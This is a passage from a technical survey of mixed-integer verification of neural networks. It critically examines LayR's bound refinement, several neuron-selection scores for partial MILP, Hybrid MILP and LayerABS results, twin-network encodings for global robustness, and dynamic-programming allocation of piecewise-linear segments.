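| II, MNIST | 700 | 7 fully connected | 3 | 2 | 6–44% | 10–57% | 16–44 min |
| III, MNIST | 14,966 | 2 convolutional, 3 fully connected | 3 | 4 | 28–32% | 28–32% | 50–51 min |
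| IV, MNIST | 20,962 | 4 convolutional, 3 fully connected | 3 | 4 | 32–37% | 53–60% | 179–215 min |
| V, MNIST | 21,262 | 4 convolutional, 6 fully connected | 3 | 4 | 37–52% | 57–80% | 250–310 min |
| VI, CIFAR-10 | 32,082 | 4 convolutional, 3 fully connected | 3 | 4 | 20–21% | 29–32% | 214–252 min |
| VII, CIFAR-10 | 87,394 | 4 convolutional, 6 fully connected | 2 | 4 | 1.2–1.4% | 2.3–4.1% | 114–176 min |

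The best result, 79.54%, was for one image on network V. On average, the first round reduced the width more than any later round, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to the ranking rule selecting the most important neurons first. The later rounds were also slower, averaging between 74 and 94 minutes each on network V, compared with about 27 minutes for the first. They were still worthwhile on that network. For the best image, the first round left 48% of the initial width, and the other three reduced this to 20%.

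On network III, the reduction for every image was the same to two decimal places after one round as after four, although the last three rounds took more than three quarters of the time. Each round took about as long as the one before, even though the added segments should have made the MILPs slower to solve. Huang and colleagues suspect that Gurobi removed most of the new integer variables before it began its search, which would mean that the ranking rule had not selected the most important neurons. Stable ReLUs with wide ranges would produce this behaviour, since their extra segments never matter, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

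The result for network VII, the largest, is much weaker than the rest. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the window, which they shortened to two layers to keep the MILPs manageable. This is plausible, but they report no run on network VII with three layers and none on network VI with two. Network VII also received few segments for its size. LayR added 644 segments to a network of 87,394 neurons, if the reported number of refined neurons covers all rounds, as it does for networks I and II.

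Four images per dataset are too few to estimate typical performance, especially when results range from 10% to 57%, as they do on network II. The CIFAR-10 sample may be even smaller. Its second and third images have identical reductions on network VI (19.73% after one round and 29.18% after four) and on network VII (1.17% and 2.29%). Two different images are very unlikely to match on all four figures to two decimal places, so one image may have been run twice or its results copied by mistake.

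The permitted changes are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image differ by about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 is too small to turn one such image into another. Liao and colleagues later tested MNIST networks with changes of 0.015 to 0.035 and a CIFAR-10 network with changes of about 0.008. Larger changes widen the pre-activation bounds and leave more ReLUs unstable, so LayR's results may not carry over to them.

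### The comparison with NNV

The only outside tool in the comparison is NNV, which represents sets of images symbolically and supports both sigmoid and convolutional layers. NNV finished on networks I to III but exceeded the 24-hour limit on the four larger ones. LayR's slowest run took a little over five hours. On the networks that both tools completed, LayR's ranges were 10.55% to 94.69% narrower than NNV's.

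These percentages depend on both the refinement and the starting bounds. The third column below gives LayR's starting width, calculated from the final width and the percentage reduction from refinement that Huang and colleagues report.

| Network and image | NNV | LayR before refinement | LayR after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, image 1 | 12.44 | 6.3 | 2.85 |
| I, image 2 | 12.78 | 2.4 | 1.52 |
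| I, image 3 | 30.36 | 29.7 | 22.10 |
| I, image 4 | 12.64 | 3.9 | 2.41 |
| II, image 1 | 10.50 | 5.2 | 2.24 |
| II, image 2 | 12.43 | 6.4 | 4.96 |
| II, image 3 | 28.44 | 28.4 | 25.44 |
| II, image 4 | 14.13 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| III, image 1 | 7.74 | 3.3 | 2.29 |
| III, image 2 | 6.72 | 4.3 | 3.07 |
| III, image 3 | 6.26 | 3.0 | 2.05 |
| III, image 4 | 4.61 | 3.5 | 2.38 |

LayR's starting range was already narrower than NNV's in 11 of the 12 cases and practically equal in the other. The headline figure of 94.69% comes from the fourth image on network II. The starting bounds for that image took 18 seconds to compute and were already about 92% narrower than NNV's. Refinement took another 44 minutes and reduced the width from 1.2 to 0.75, with no measurable gain in the second round. In this case, the comparison mostly shows that ERAN gives tighter bounds than NNV.

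NNV was also much faster on the two smallest networks, taking 6 to 12 seconds while LayR took 15 to 45 minutes. On network III, the times were similar, with NNV taking 23 to 99 minutes and LayR about 52. Huang and colleagues suggest that the test put NNV at a disadvantage. NNV's designers had evaluated it on attacks that brighten a small number of pixels, whereas here every pixel could vary independently.

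RefineZono would have been a more informative baseline because it also refines bounds layer by layer. Huang and colleagues take their starting bounds from ERAN, which includes RefineZono, but they do not compare LayR with RefineZono's refinement procedure. That comparison would have required at least one additional network that used only ReLU, because RefineZono handles only piecewise linear activations and all seven test networks contain sigmoids. The experiments therefore do not show whether LayR's window and gradual segments work better than RefineZono's combination of exact MILPs and linear programs.

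### Binary variables, window length and rounds

LayR tightens bounds both by adding segments and by solving new optimisation problems for the selected neurons. To separate these effects, Huang and colleagues ran the algorithm on networks III, IV and V without adding segments. Every MILP then reduces to a linear program, while the window, ranking and rounds stay the same.

The linear version was much faster. It worked well on network III but gave worse results than the version with binary variables on the deeper networks IV and V. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the dependencies between layers, which single polygons capture less accurately than several segments do.

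This ablation is the most direct evidence in the paper that the binary variables are worth the extra computing time, but it covers only three networks. It also doesn't test whether a linear program, which is much faster, would do better with a longer window or more recomputed neurons in the time LayR takes to solve its MILPs. The examples with u − v and from Wang and colleagues show that a longer linear encoding can beat a shorter exact one. A fair test would give both versions the same time, with the window chosen separately for each.

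Huang and colleagues also varied the three settings one at a time on the same networks: the window size (one, two or three layers), the number of rounds (one to four), and the number of refined neurons (a quarter, half or all of the default). Increasing any of the three usually narrowed the range, and the solving time rose steeply. The number of integer variables grows in proportion to each setting, and refining a single neuron in the last round may require an MILP with hundreds of them.

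The exceptions are unsurprising because adding an evenly spaced segment can loosen the output bound. Each test changes one setting and leaves the other two at their defaults, so the tests don't show which combination is best for a fixed amount of time. For example, they don't show whether an extra hour would be better used on a longer window or another round.

### Narrower ranges and proved properties

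LayR's experiments report how much narrower a range became, not how many properties the tool could prove, and a much narrower range may not let it prove any more. Robustness depends on the differences between outputs, so the range of the correct output alone is not enough to prove it. If the correct output's lower limit rises from 2 to 5 but another output's upper limit is 6, the ranges still don't show whether the network is robust. The original range may also have been enough already, in which case the extra hours of refinement proved nothing new.

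A percentage reduction also depends on how loose the starting bounds were. Reducing a width from 10 to 5 removes nearly all of the excess if the true width is 4.9, but only about half of it if the true width is 0.5. Huang and colleagues don't estimate the true range. They could have sampled inputs or run a gradient attack to get actual network outputs, then compared the computed width with the spread of those outputs, which is a lower bound on the true width.

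Wang and colleagues provide such a reference for their successor method, which bounds how much an output can change when any input in the whole domain changes slightly. The method combines LayR's window with exact encodings of a limited number of neurons. They select these neurons by the height of the ReLU triangle, −ab/(b − a), instead of the width of the bounds, so they never select stable neurons. On the four smallest networks, with 8 to 32 hidden neurons, the computed bound exceeded the exact one by 13% to 40%. On the three largest, with 1,416 to 5,824 hidden neurons, it was less than three times the largest change an attack found. Those runs took 3.3 to 4.8 hours, while the exact methods could not finish a network with 64 neurons in a day.

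They also used a bound of this kind to assess the safety of a simulated cruise-control system, in which a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. The controller keeps the car safe if the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. The verifier proved that small changes to the image can shift the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's ordinary error adds 0.0730, for a total of 0.1298, so the range is narrow enough to stay within the limit. The safety argument is not a complete proof, because the ordinary error is only the largest one observed on a dataset.

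The later work is therefore stronger evidence for the window than the original experiments, although it used exact ReLU encodings rather than LayR's gradually refined polygons. For sigmoid networks, LayR's own results remain the main evidence. Huang and colleagues say the method's main weakness is efficiency, because larger settings quickly produce too many integer variables, and they suggest selecting neurons by their effect on the output.

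## Choosing which neurons receive binary variables

LayR ranks neurons by the width of their bounds and an outgoing weight, but Huang and colleagues suspected that on at least one network this rule missed the neurons that mattered most. If the optimum of the linear program already gives a neuron its correct output, adding a binary variable for that neuron alone doesn't change the bound, because the optimum remains feasible. Liao and colleagues therefore use the solution of a linear program to choose neurons in a verifier for ReLU networks that gives binary variables to only a few neurons at a time.

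### Partial MILP

A partial MILP uses a binary variable for each ReLU in a chosen set X and the triangle relaxation for every other unstable ReLU. In the four-constraint encoding, the variable z must be 0 or 1 for neurons in X and can take any value from 0 to 1 for the rest. An empty X gives the triangle LP, and an X containing every unstable neuron encodes the network exactly. Any choice in between is sound, because allowing fractional z only adds solutions.

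The algorithm computes bounds for every neuron in turn:

1. Bound the first hidden layer by interval arithmetic, which is exact there because the inputs vary independently.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, choose the K earlier neurons that matter most to it.
3. Open those K neurons, maximise and minimise the target neuron's pre-activation, and store the results as its bounds.
4. Continue layer by layer to the output.

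LayR accumulates segments from round to round. Here each target neuron has its own open set, which doesn't carry over to the next target. Neurons in the same layer don't need each other's bounds, so a computer can process them in parallel.

With K open neurons there are 2^K ways to set the binary variables, so one optimisation needs at most 2^K linear programs. For 500 neurons with 20 open neurons each, the limit is about a billion linear programs in total. A single exact MILP with 500 unstable neurons has 2^500 settings, a number with 151 digits. Solvers normally need far fewer linear programs than either limit. Fixing K makes the method incomplete, because most neurons stay relaxed and some verification questions go unanswered.

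### Three scoring rules on one network

The network below extends the one that computes the larger of two numbers:

f = ReLU(v₁ − v₂) + v₂ + 2·ReLU(v₃) − 3·ReLU(v₄)

The inputs v₁ and v₂ range over [0, 1], and v₃ and v₄ over [−1, 1], so all three ReLUs have pre-activation bounds [−1, 1]. The true maximum is 3, and the triangle LP gives 3.5. Suppose the verifier can give a binary variable to only one neuron.

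LayR's rule, in the form Liao and colleagues use, multiplies the width of the neuron's range by the absolute value of its weight to the target.

A second kind of score comes from branch-and-bound verifiers, which must choose the next ReLU to split. Liao and colleagues adapt two such scores, BaB-SR and FSB, which differ only in how they treat the constants in the weighted sums. Without constants, both equal the height of the neuron's triangle, −ab/(b − a), times an estimate of the neuron's weight on the target. For a neuron directly before the target, the estimate is the actual weight. For an earlier neuron, the estimate is a sum over all paths to the target, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the chord slopes, b/(b − a), of the neurons in between. If the estimate is negative and the verifier is maximising, the score is zero.

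The solution-aware score requires solving the triangle LP once. If the solution gives a neuron with weight w the pre-activation x and the output y, its score is

w · (y − ReLU(x)).

This is the neuron's error at the LP's optimum, multiplied by its weight.

| Neuron | Weight | LP solution (x, y) | Range × weight | Branching score | Solution-aware score | Actual reduction of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
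| ReLU(v₁ − v₂) | 1 | (0, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(v₃) | 2 | (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(v₄) | −3 | (−1, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule ranks a different neuron first. The range rule selects the third neuron, but because its weight is negative, the LP solution already gives it the smallest output the triangle allows, which is the correct output. The branching score excludes the third neuron because of its negative weight and selects the second. At x = 1 the second neuron's triangle has no height, so there is no error to remove. Only the solution-aware score depends on where the optimum lies. It selects the first neuron, and giving that neuron a binary variable lowers the bound to the true maximum.

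### Why the solution-aware score never underestimates

The exact benefit of opening a neuron is the LP bound minus the bound with that neuron open. Computing it would require solving one MILP for each candidate neuron. The solution-aware score requires solving only one LP for all candidates, and Liao and colleagues prove that the score is never smaller than the exact benefit.

For a neuron directly before the target, the proof replaces the neuron's output y in the LP solution with ReLU(x) and keeps every other neuron's value. This lowers the target by exactly w(y − ReLU(x)), which is the score. The altered solution satisfies all the constraints of the problem with this neuron open, so opening the neuron can't lower the bound by more than the score. If the score is zero, opening the neuron on its own doesn't lower the bound at all.

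For a neuron m two layers before the target, the change also passes through the neurons in the layer between them. Let m feed neuron n with weight c and n feed the target with weight d.

1. Correcting m changes its output by Δ = ReLU(x_m) − y_m, which is zero or negative.
2. The pre-activation of n changes by cΔ.
3. If d > 0, the LP had put n's output on the chord, the upper side of the triangle. The output moves along the chord, by cΔ·b/(b − a), where a and b are n's bounds.
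4. If d < 0, the LP had put n's output on the ReLU itself, so the new output is ReLU(x_n + cΔ).
5. The score of m is the resulting fall in the target, added up over all neurons n.

The branching score can be too low or too high here. Suppose c = d = −1, both neurons have bounds of [−1, 1], and the LP solution has x_m = 0 and y_m = 0.5. Correcting m raises x_n by 0.5. If x_n was 0.3, n's output rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the correct score is 0.5. If x_n was −0.8, n's output stays at zero and the correct score is zero. The branching score is 0.25 in both cases because it uses the average slope of the triangle regardless of which side of zero the optimum is on.

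For neurons two layers back, the printed proof doesn't check that the shifted value of x_n stays within n's stored bounds. It always does if those bounds are no tighter than the ones the triangle LP would give. Partial MILP stores tighter bounds, so the guarantee then depends on this condition. The check is unnecessary for neurons directly before the target.

The guarantee also holds only when a single neuron is opened. Once several are open, the optimum can move to a point where a neuron that scored zero has a large error. The ranking is therefore a heuristic for choosing a set of K neurons, even though each score is a valid limit for its own neuron.

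The argument for the last layer does not require ReLU. For a sigmoid neuron, w(y − σ(x)) limits how far adding segments at that neuron could lower the LP bound, because every sound polygon contains the point (x, σ(x)). Liao and colleagues ran all their experiments on ReLU networks, so there is no evidence of how well this score would rank sigmoid neurons.

### Fewer binary variables for the same accuracy

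The main test of the rules uses CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 16,634 ReLUs. For each target neuron in the fourth layer, Liao and colleagues gave binary variables to up to 30 neurons and measured the average width of the resulting bounds. Four neurons chosen by the solution-aware score gave about the same width as 24 chosen by LayR's rule. Ten chosen by the solution-aware score gave tighter bounds, as tight as those from 22 chosen by the branching score. On a second image, the branching score needed about three times as many neurons as the solution-aware score.

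Liao and colleagues limit LayR's rule to neurons in the layer immediately before the target and blame this restriction for its poor accuracy, but LayR itself can refine neurons in every layer of its window. The weight in LayR's score is limited to the next layer. The factor of six therefore reflects both a cruder score and a smaller choice of neurons, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The comparison with the branching score is cleaner because that score also covers earlier layers.

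A score that works well for choosing neurons can work poorly for deciding the order in which to branch on them. Liao and colleagues kept the solution-aware set fixed and varied the order in which Gurobi branched on the set's variables. With 45 open neurons, the solution-aware order took 448 seconds, compared with 252 for Gurobi's own order and 251 for the branching-score order. With 60 open neurons, the times were 971, 306 and 281 seconds. The solution-aware score describes a single LP solution, which stops being relevant once the solver branches away from it, while the branching score is less precise but applies to the whole tree.

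### Solving time against the number of open neurons

Liao and colleagues measured how time grows with K in the third layer of a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons:

| Open neurons | Time | Average width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
| 25 | 139.9 s | 1.06 |
| 29 | 373.1 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (all) | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

Opening 20 neurons achieves 71% of the possible tightening in just over 1% of the time. Up to about 20 neurons, Gurobi avoids most of the combinations and the time grows slowly. From 20 to 29, the time doubles with roughly every three neurons added, while the 2^K limit doubles with each one. This trend doesn't continue in the last row, where opening 87 more neurons multiplies the time by only nine. This could be because the solver reached a time limit or because many of the neurons hardly affect the search.

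The usual alternative is to give every unstable neuron a binary variable and stop the solver early. In a deeper layer of a small digit network, partial MILP with binary variables for six neurons reached an average width of 2.80 in 21 seconds, while the full MILP took 407 seconds to reach the same width. The full MILP would in principle give a tighter bound if run long enough, but its bound was looser within a practical time limit. On the output layer of CNN-B-Adv, partial MILP was also more accurate and more than ten times faster.

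Besides the choice of neurons, the accuracy of bounds in early layers also matters. When Liao and colleagues bounded the second layer with a plain LP, the bounds in the third layer were much wider for the same number of open neurons. For this reason, they solve many small MILPs, two per neuron, instead of a few large ones at the output.

### Hybrid MILP on seven networks

Partial MILP wastes time on questions that a faster method can settle. Hybrid MILP, the complete tool of Liao and colleagues, therefore starts with α,β-CROWN, a GPU-based branch-and-bound verifier that won the four annual verification competitions up to 2024. After 10 seconds, or 30 on the two larger hard networks, it runs partial MILP on the images that are still undecided.

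The tool opens fewer neurons for targets in deeper layers because the MILPs grow. In the fully connected networks, it opens 48 neurons for each target in the second layer, 21 to 24 in the third and 11 to 14 in the fourth. The number falls to between one and four in the eighth layer, then rises to between 14 and 17 for each output. Within these ranges, the tool opens a further neuron only if its score exceeds 0.01. In CNN-B-Adv, it opens 200 neurons for the second layer and between 45 and 300 for the outputs.

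The table shows the share of 100 images for which each method neither proved nor refuted robustness, and the average time per image. A name such as 5×100 means five layers of 100 neurons each.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 30 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 55% (19 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 47% (17 s) | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
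| MNIST 8×100 | 58% (20 s) | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 55% (18 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 51% (16 s) | 50% (1,002 s) | – | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 22% (9 s) | 20% (373 s) | – | 11% (417 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) | – | 0% (2 s) |

Raising the time limit of α,β-CROWN from 30 to 2,000 seconds settles at most five more images per network. On each of the six hard networks, Hybrid MILP settles 9 to 46 more images than α,β-CROWN does with the 2,000-second limit. A full MILP verified only 40% of the images on the 5×100 network, even with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

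Refined β-CROWN is the more informative baseline. It solves full MILPs to bound neurons in the early layers, then branches from those bounds. On the four smallest networks this alone resolves most of the undecided images, so most of the improvement over α,β-CROWN there comes from using MILPs for hidden neurons at all. Careful selection adds a smaller gain, resolving no more images on 5×100, one more on 5×200, and six and eight more on the two networks with eight layers. It also makes it feasible to use MILPs for hidden neurons on 6×500 and CNN-B-Adv, where Refined β-CROWN can't run.

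Liao and colleagues chose hard instances. The first six networks were not trained to be easy to verify, and α,β-CROWN was already known to perform poorly on them. The ResNet has 107,496 ReLUs, over 200 times as many as the 5×100 network, yet α,β-CROWN settles every image in about two seconds because the network was trained to be easy to verify. That training reduced its accuracy to only 29%. According to Liao and colleagues, competition benchmarks mostly consist of instances that take tens of seconds, and on those Hybrid MILP would perform much like α,β-CROWN, because it runs α,β-CROWN first.

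Partial MILP ran on 20 threads of a 32-core processor, while α,β-CROWN ran on more than 4,096 graphics-card threads. Liao and colleagues chose the numbers of open neurons for Partial MILP by experiment, so that each hidden layer would take about the same time, but they ran α,β-CROWN with its published settings. Neither the hardware nor the tuning could easily explain a difference of 40 images, but the timings on CNN-B-Adv, 417 seconds against 373, are weak evidence of which method needs less computation.

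Some solver calls take much longer than average. On the image timed for each hard network, a call took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds on average at the standard settings. On CNN-B-Adv, one call with around 200 open neurons took 609 seconds.

### Weight signs and whole open layers

The third neuron of the small network illustrates a rule that can be applied without solving an LP. When a verifier maximises f, a neuron with a negative weight needs only the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. At the optimum, y is as small as these constraints allow, which is ReLU(x), so the neuron is exact without a binary variable. When the verifier minimises f, the same holds for neurons with positive weights. If the signs are evenly mixed, half the binary variables in the layer before the target are unnecessary. The rule doesn't extend to earlier layers, where a neuron can raise the target along one path and lower it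 along another.

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, build an encoding on this rule and combine it with a partial MILP that opens whole layers instead of selected neurons. Their verifier, LayerABS, works in three stages:

1. It tries to prove the property with linear bounds alone.
2. If that fails, it encodes the last two layers before each target exactly and keeps linear bounds for the earlier ones. It treats each hidden layer in turn as the last, so the sign rule applies every time.
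3. If the question is still open, it encodes the whole network exactly, which makes the method complete.

Xu and colleagues ran both encodings with and without the stages, on 100 images per network with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The table shows how many images timed out.

| MNIST network | Full MILP, ordinary encoding | Full MILP, sign rule | LayerABS, ordinary encoding | LayerABS, sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
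| 5×50 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| 5×80 | 24 | 22 | 18 | 17 |
| 6×100 | 38 | 36 | 17 | 17 |
| 9×100 | 48 | 45 | 17 | 16 |
| 10×80 | 27 | 26 | 12 | 10 |
| 9×200 | 79 | 78 | 26 | 25 |

The sign rule shortens the full MILP's average time on solved images by 10% to 30% but prevents at most three timeouts per network, whereas the stages prevent up to 53. The second stage alone verifies 37 to 54 of the 100 images, so exact encodings of two layers are often enough when the verifier applies them to every layer in turn. As in the Hybrid MILP results, tighter bounds on hidden neurons help more than a smaller encoding of the same problem.

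Xu and colleagues also tested a version without the third stage, which opens three layers at a time and stops the solver after 30 seconds. On the 9×200 network, this version proved 86 images robust, compared with 75 for the complete verifier and 79 for PRIMA, a method that relaxes several neurons jointly. Solving every hidden neuron's MILP to optimality can use time that would be better spent on later layers. Xu and colleagues did not compare LayerABS with Hybrid MILP, so it is still unknown whether selecting individual neurons works better than opening whole layers.

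Their paper also states that no complete encoding can use fewer binary variables than theirs unless P = NP. This can be true only of the worst case. For example, if two neurons are always active on the same inputs, one binary variable can serve both.

### Two copies of the network for global robustness

Local robustness concerns small changes to one input. Global robustness requires that outputs differ by at most ε for every pair of inputs in the domain that differ by at most δ. Nearly every ReLU is unstable over the whole domain, so the choice of which neurons receive binary variables matters even more than in the local case. Liao and colleagues list global properties as future work.

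A direct encoding contains two copies of the network and links them only at the inputs and outputs. This works if every ReLU is encoded exactly, but relaxing each copy separately loses most of the information that the two copies receive nearly the same input.

The twin-network encoding of Wang and colleagues links the copies at every neuron. For a neuron with pre-activation x in the first copy and x + Δx in the second, it adds the difference of the outputs as a variable:

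Δy = ReLU(x + Δx) − ReLU(x).

Since ReLU never falls and never rises faster than its input, Δy always lies between 0 and Δx. If Δx ranges over [l, u] with l ≤ 0 ≤ u, the convex hull of the possible pairs (Δx, Δy) is the trapezium

l(u − Δx)/(u − l) ≤ Δy ≤ u(Δx − l)/(u − l).

The relaxed program uses the triangle for the first copy and this trapezium for the difference, so it doesn't have to relax the second copy separately.

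Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with the network ReLU(ReLU(v₁ + 0.5v₂) − ReLU(−0.5v₁ + v₂)), where both inputs range over [−1, 1] and can change by up to 0.1. Each hidden pre-activation, and therefore each hidden output, can change by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The difference between the two hidden outputs can then change by at most 0.3, and so can the final output. Without variables for the differences between the two copies of the network, a layer-by-layer analysis shows only that each copy's output lies in [0, 1.5].

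| Method | Computed range of the output change |
|---|---|
| Exact | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| Separate copies, exact layer by layer | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| Separate copies, linear program | [−2.85, 1.5] |
| Linked copies, exact layer by layer | [−0.3, 0.3] |
| Linked copies, linear program | [−0.275, 0.275] |

The linked LP has no binary variables, but its range is less than a fifth as wide as the one from separate copies with exact layers. Adding the right continuous variables can therefore narrow the range more than giving neurons binary variables in a poor encoding. *VHAGaR*, the verifier in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024), also encodes two copies as a mixed-integer program and computes dependencies between their variables. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses branching to verify the same kind of property.

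Wang and colleagues still give some neurons binary variables, in a step they call selective refinement. They score each neuron by the greatest vertical gap in its relaxation, which is the height of the triangle or, for the trapezium, the larger of |l| and |u|. They gave binary variables to half of the neurons in small networks that predict fuel consumption, and to 30 per layer in digit classifiers. The score doesn't depend on the weights or the LP's solution, so this method, much like LayR's rule, can select neurons that don't affect the bound.

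The running times show how quickly exact methods become impractical for global properties:

| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact MILP | Twin-network encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s |

No exact value is available for the digit classifiers, so the bound was compared with the largest change an attack found. It was 1.7 to 1.9 times that change for networks with one or two convolutional layers, and 2.9 times for the network with three. The relaxation probably loosens with depth, although a weaker attack on the deepest network would also raise the ratio.

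Wang and colleagues also tested the certified limit for the cruise-control network in simulation. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, the size covered by the proof, attacks never pushed the error in the distance estimate above the safe limit of 0.14 in more than 1,000 minutes of driving. With changes of up to 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but no unsafe state followed. With changes of up to 10/255, about 17% of the simulations became unsafe.

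## Dividing a fixed number of segments among neurons

A ReLU needs at most one binary variable, so a verifier only has to choose which neurons get one. For a smooth activation function, it must also choose how many segments to use. LayR ranks the neurons and adds segments one at a time. Schwartz and colleagues instead fix the total number of segments across the network, which also fixes the number of binary variables. They then compute the division among neurons that minimises a bound on the output error. Each activation function is replaced with one straight piece per segment, and the pieces meet on the curve.

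### The best breakpoints for one function

A function with k pieces has k − 1 inner breakpoints, and trying every combination soon takes too long. In 1961 Bellman solved the similar problem of finding the line segments with the best least-squares fit to a curve. He used dynamic programming, which builds the solution of a large problem from stored solutions of smaller ones. A follow-up, *Further remarks on line segment curve-fitting using dynamic programming*, required the segments to end on the curve. Bellman and Kotkin (1962), in *On the Approximation of Curves by Line Segments Using Dynamic Programming — II*, hoped to extend the technique to problems in several dimensions, such as trajectories. Schwartz and colleagues minimise the largest error instead of the squared error, because a sound verifier needs an error bound that holds at every point.

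The algorithm allows breakpoints only on a grid. Let d(i, j) be the largest distance between the curve and its chord from grid point i to grid point j. Let E_k(j) be the smallest error with which k pieces can cover the curve from the left end to j. Then E₁(j) = d(0, j), and for more pieces

E_k(j) = min over i < j of max(E_k₋₁(i), d(i, j)).

Here i is the point where the last piece starts. The best way to cover everything to the left of i is already in storage. (Schwartz and colleagues run the recursion from the other end, with the same result.)

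For tanh on [0, 2] with grid points 0.5 apart, the chords have these errors:

| Piece starts at | ends at 0.5 | ends at 1 | ends at 1.5 | ends at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.082 | 0.183 | 0.283 |
| 0.5 | | 0.023 | 0.078 | 0.138 |
| 1 | | | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| 1.5 | | | | 0.007 |

With two pieces, a breakpoint at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 gives an error of 0.138, 0.082 or 0.183 respectively, so 1 is best. With three pieces, the last one should also start at 1. The first two can cover [0, 1] with an error of 0.023, and the last has an error of 0.043, so the overall error is the larger of the two, 0.043. A single run of this procedure gives the errors for one to four pieces, which are 0.283, 0.082, 0.043 and 0.023.

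A finer grid would move the two-piece breakpoint to about 0.88 and lower the error from 0.082 to 0.060, but the running time grows with the cube of the number of grid points. The program measures errors only at grid points, so the true error may be larger between them. Schwartz and colleagues prove that the excess is at most the grid spacing times the sum of the curve's steepest slope and the pieces' steepest slope. For tanh with a spacing of 0.001, adding 0.002 to the measured error keeps the method sound.

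### From local errors to the output error

The same local error can matter a great deal at one neuron and hardly at all at another. As in any composition of approximations, each function multiplies the error in its input by at most its steepest slope and adds its own approximation error, e. Applying this layer by layer gives a bound for a network with N functions:

output error ≤ W₁e₁ + W₂e₂ + … + W_N e_N.

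The factor W is the function's sensitivity. It equals the product of the steepest slopes and the absolute weights along each path from the function to the output, summed over all paths.

For example, take a network with three neurons, whose activation functions are A, B and C:

f(v₁, v₂) = C(2·A(v₁)) + 0.5·B(v₂)

If C is never steeper than 2, an error in A doubles before it reaches C and can double again there, so A has sensitivity 4. B has sensitivity 0.5 and C has sensitivity 1.

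### Choosing the pieces as a knapsack problem

Suppose the dynamic program produces the following errors, invented for this example. C is a curve with three sharp bends, so a close fit needs at least four pieces.

| Pieces | Error of A | × 4 | Error of B | × 0.5 | Error of C | × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
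| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With nine pieces to share, three rules give these results:

| Rule | Pieces for A, B, C | Bound on the output error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3, 3, 3 | 1.675 |
| One piece at a time, largest reduction first | 5, 3, 1 | 1.215 |
| Optimal | 4, 1, 4 | 0.800 |

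The optimal allocation halves the bound without using more binary variables than equal shares. Adding one piece at a time does not find this allocation because the second and third pieces for C each reduce the error by only 0.05, so the rule never adds the fourth, which reduces it by 0.70.

Finding the optimum is a multi-choice knapsack problem, in which items come in groups and the solver must take exactly one from each group without exceeding a total weight. Here each function is a group, each row of its table is an item, and the number of pieces is the weight. The problem is NP-complete in general because it includes the ordinary knapsack problem, where each group offers a choice between taking an object and leaving it. But the weights here are small whole numbers, so a second dynamic program can solve it quickly by going through the functions one by one and storing the smallest weighted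 error for each number of pieces used so far. Schwartz and colleagues used an integer-programming solver in their tests.

A February 2026 version of their paper instead fixed the permitted error and minimised the number of pieces. That suits a user who knows how much error a proof can tolerate, but the resulting MILP may be too large to solve.

The bound on the output error limits the distance between the real network's output and that of its piecewise-linear approximation. Since the MILP's error variables can have either sign, the real output can lie on one side of the approximation and the MILP's optimum on the other. The computed maximum can therefore exceed the true maximum by up to twice the bound.

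### An abstraction built once per network

Schwartz and colleagues compute the pieces and errors over each function's whole domain before any queries about the network. They call the result an abstraction and reuse it for every query. LayR instead recomputes its polygons for each query as the pre-activation bounds tighten.

Reusing an approximation saves time when a user has many queries about one network, but the error term does not shrink for an easy query. For example, a four-piece approximation of tanh on [0, 2] has an error of 0.023. If a query restricts the pre-activation to [1.2, 1.3], only one piece is relevant, but the MILP still allows an error of 0.023 in either direction, a band of height 0.047. A single polygon drawn for [1.2, 1.3] has a height of 0.001 and needs no binary variable. The other three pieces count toward the fixed number of segments but do not help with this query.

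### Tests on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Allocation should matter most in networks whose functions differ widely in shape. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), every connection has its own learned function φ of one variable, and each neuron only adds up the values that arrive:

x_j = φ_j,₁(h₁) + φ_j,₂(h₂) + … + φ_j,ₙ(hₙ).

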